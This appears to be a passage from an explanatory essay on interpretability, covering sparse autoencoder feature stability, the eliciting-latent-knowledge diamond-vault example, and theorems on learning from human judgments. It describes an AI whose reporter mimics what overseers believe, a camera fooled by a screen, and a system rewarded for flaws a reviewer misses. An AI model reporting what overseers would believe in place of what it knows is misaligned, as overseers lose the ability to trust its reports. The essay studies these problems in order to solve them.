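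The unstable features don't seem to hide the machine's most interesting concepts. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, they were active less often than stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when four times as many were removed. Their automatically written descriptions also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. This is mildly reassuring, although the program writing the descriptions may fall back on spelling when it fails to identify what a feature's examples have in common.

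As a group, the unstable features lie in much the same region of activation space from run to run, but each autoencoder divides that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, stored in lists of 32 numbers. They gave 80 features their own directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the learned versions of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

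If people had words for only the 80 features, they would measure a nearly perfect record on those, which would be badly misleading about the other 20. The arrangement is artificial, but real networks also have concepts that need more than one direction, as the days of the week can. Barez and colleagues explain that the underlying difficulty arises when the directions in a dictionary lie close together, because several combinations of features can then produce the same activation, and the activation alone doesn't determine which is right.

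So the third premise is not reliably true even within GPT-2. An autoencoder recovers some of the model's features repeatedly but others hardly ever, and we don't know which group most machine-only concepts resemble.

### A diamond behind a screen

The fourth premise concerns the check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond to explain the main difficulty. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions, and chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place.

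To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the screen somehow. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting it to report what it represents. The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a second network that is in effect a large probe. It reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond there?" People supply the training answers for cases they are sure about.

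Training could produce two different reporters. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator can search those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The table gives each reporter's answers.

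| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crude photograph over the lens | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless screen | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters agree on every case that people can label correctly, so accuracy on those cases can't distinguish them. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator will score higher, because it makes the same mistakes.

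Christiano and colleagues look for ways round this by proposing a training strategy, trying to construct a case where it fails, and revising it. One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results using knowledge of the plan. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer, who would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

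People could also use AI assistants to extend their understanding before they label anything. But training a network may produce some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than even AI-assisted scientific research needs, so the predictor could still know things that people don't. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might not include the concepts of diamonds or thieves, and then they couldn't use it to answer the question. This is the problem of *ontology mismatch*, where the machine and the person divide the world into different concepts.

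A different approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translator gets more complicated as the gap between the two ontologies grows. If the predictor represents only physical fields, the translator has to recover atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can work out how many people are in a room.

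One could also penalise a reporter for reading the late stages of the predictor's calculation, which contain the finished video. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber tampers with the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Early in the calculation, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it will be. A reporter penalised for reading later stages could learn to say at that point that the diamond is safe.

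The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on camera. A pure human simulator would fail this test because it bases its answers only on the video. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a reporter might pass by responding to some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

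These examples show what could happen, not what usually happens. Christiano and colleagues looked for strategies that work in the worst case, and they thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce a direct translator. Their argument against the fourth premise requires only that a perfect score on labelled cases doesn't show which reporter we have, and that seems hard to deny.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Its diamond example, though, uses a concept that people and the machine share, so everyone understands the question. The check fails because the machine knows more about one particular case. If only the machine had the concept, people wouldn't know what to ask.

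Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they don't learn their features from human answers. But it can return when someone names a feature, because they look at its strongest examples and describe what a person would see in them. Such a description of the "bed" unit in VGG-16 failed on the altered ski resort.

### When the labelled cases are varied enough

More labelled cases help only if they are the right kind. We can describe each case in the vault with two numbers, d and v, where d is 1 if the diamond is there and v is 1 if the video shows a diamond. If the reporter's answer is a weighted sum of d and v, the direct translator uses the weights (1, 0) and the human simulator uses (0, 1).

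In every case that people can label, d and v are equal, so the case is either (1, 1) or (0, 0). Both reporters fit a million such cases perfectly, and so does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. One correctly labelled case of (0, 1), where the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, would fix the weights at (1, 0).

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general theorem of this sort. They study how to infer what a person values from the scores the person gives to an AI system's behaviour, but the algebra is the same. Let λ(x) list how strongly each feature is really present in a possible behaviour x, and let ε(o) list how strongly the person believes each feature is present in a judged case o. The value of a behaviour is a weighted sum of its features. The person's scores determine the value of every behaviour if,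 for each x, there are numbers z(o) such that

λ(x) = Σ z(o) ε(o),

where the sum runs over all the judged cases. In other words, researchers must be able to build every possible combination of features by adding and subtracting the ones people have judged. If nothing is known about the weights in advance, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

In one example, a child scores four stories. The numbers in each list give the amount of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

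| Story | Features | Child's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 4 |

From stories 2 and 4 we can work out a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four well-chosen stories are enough to predict the child's score for any other story made of these features. Background knowledge can replace a missing case. If we already knew that the weights for scariness and moral lessons were equal and opposite, we wouldn't need story 3.

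In another example, a reviewer scores blocks of computer code, one of which contains a security flaw that the reviewer overlooks. The reviewer believes no block has a flaw, so the scores are compatible with the reviewer giving flaws any weight, including a positive one. A system that learned from these scores might be rewarded for writing insecure code. Adding one block where the reviewer does notice a flaw solves the problem, even though the reviewer still misses the other flaw. But this solution requires the researchers to know what the reviewer believed about each block.

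A machine-only concept is like a flaw that the reviewer never notices. People never believe it is present, so its entry is zero in every case, and no number of judged cases can determine its weight. Good results on labelled cases can therefore determine a translation only for the combinations of features that people notice.

According to Lang and Forré, researchers do not always need to know a person's exact concepts. They can use a richer system's features instead, provided that a linear map turns those features into the person's and also reproduces the person's beliefs about the judged cases. Lang and Forré suggest that sparse autoencoders may provide such maps. These would help researchers find human concepts inside a machine, but would not help them describe whatever the maps leave out.

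### An impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that the problem with the two reporters extends beyond vaults and the strategies people have tried. They consider an evaluator who rewards the answers of a *robustly capable* system, one that gets the best possible reward under every change of circumstances it is tested on.

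If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every robustly capable system will give the answers that the evaluator believes, right or wrong. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training strategy that doesn't favor any robustly capable system over another may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

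A software engineer might label a thousand pieces of code as correct or faulty and get every label right. A system trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions would differ only when a fault was too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The second result shows that training may go wrong but not how often, so success is possible but not guaranteed. The proof assumes that people and the machine describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without ontology mismatch. Dropping this assumption would probably make the problem worse, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if the question has no counterpart in the machine's model.

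Friedl and colleagues' result covers strategies that look only at a system's behaviour. Looking inside could give researchers a reason to prefer one capable system to another, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of training feedback. But researchers have to show that those methods work, and if the evidence is again a good score on cases that people could label, the same ambiguity returns.

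### Checks without a human answer key

Some checks take their answers from the machine itself, so people don't need to know the concept beforehand.

One way to test a feature is to change it and see what happens. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to the concept it is supposed to represent. If removing a feature makes a Go engine lose more games, the engine was probably using it, whatever it stands for. The third test is harder when the concept has no human name, because researchers have to say what the concept covers. They might instead use a set of examples, checking that the change affects new positions of the same kind and leaves others alone. *PhysSAE* is somewhat encouraging because its measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable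 when the physics networks were retrained, though individual features varied from one autoencoder to another.

Researchers can also test whether a description predicts a feature's activity on new inputs. They check the predictions against the machine's activations, so the test also works for unfamiliar concepts. The inputs need to be varied enough to distinguish between rival descriptions, such as "elephant" and "elephant skin".

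However, a description that predicts a feature's activity well doesn't establish that the feature is a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic descriptions of the features still predicted their activity well. But the share of features that were stable across training runs with different seeds fell sharply. Repeating the training is therefore a useful additional check, and it doesn't require describing the features. Researchers may not have to repeat it every time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that six statistics from a single run could rank stable features above unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.87.

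Teaching a weaker model, as Schut and colleagues did with earlier versions of AlphaZero, can show that a concept's examples have something learnable in common. But if the test is agreement with the teacher, the student gets credit for learning the teacher's mistakes. For example, a student of KataGo could learn from it to ignore encircled groups. Scoring the student by games won against varied opponents would be safer.

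Withholding known concepts, as in the fish and butterfly tests, prevents a method from relying on their labels while it searches. This gives a fairer estimate of r but no direct estimate of u, because the hidden concepts are still human ones. Researchers could make the test more informative by hiding concepts that are rare or need several directions, since those seem hardest to recover. They could also train a network on a task that depends on an odd rule they invented. They would then know the correct answer for a concept nobody uses, although it would still be one that someone could write down.

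The table sets out what each method or check depends on, and whether researchers still have it when a concept is machine-only.

| Method or check | What it needs | Does that survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Human labels for every concept on its list | No. Other information can enter only unnamed, through leakage |
| Probe or concept vector | Labelled examples of a concept chosen beforehand | No |
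| Network Dissection | Human outlines or a list of words | No. It may return the nearest wrong word |
| Reporter trained on human answers | Correct answers for cases varied enough to rule out a human simulator | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations, and people to rank and name the features | The activations do, but existing words may not be enough for the names |
| Comparing chosen and rejected moves | The machine's own preferences | Yes, for finding candidates |
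| Changing a feature | Access to the network and an effect to measure | Yes, for whether the machine uses it. Checking a description also requires a predicted effect |
| Predicting a feature's activity | A description, and new inputs that separate it from its rivals | Yes, if people can find a usable description |
| Repeating the training with new seeds | Several runs, or statistics that predict their agreement | Yes, but a stable feature can still have the wrong name |
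| Teaching a weaker model | A student that can learn from the examples | Yes, for concepts within the student's reach |
| Withholding known concepts | Human labels hidden from the method | No. The labels cover only shared or planted concepts |
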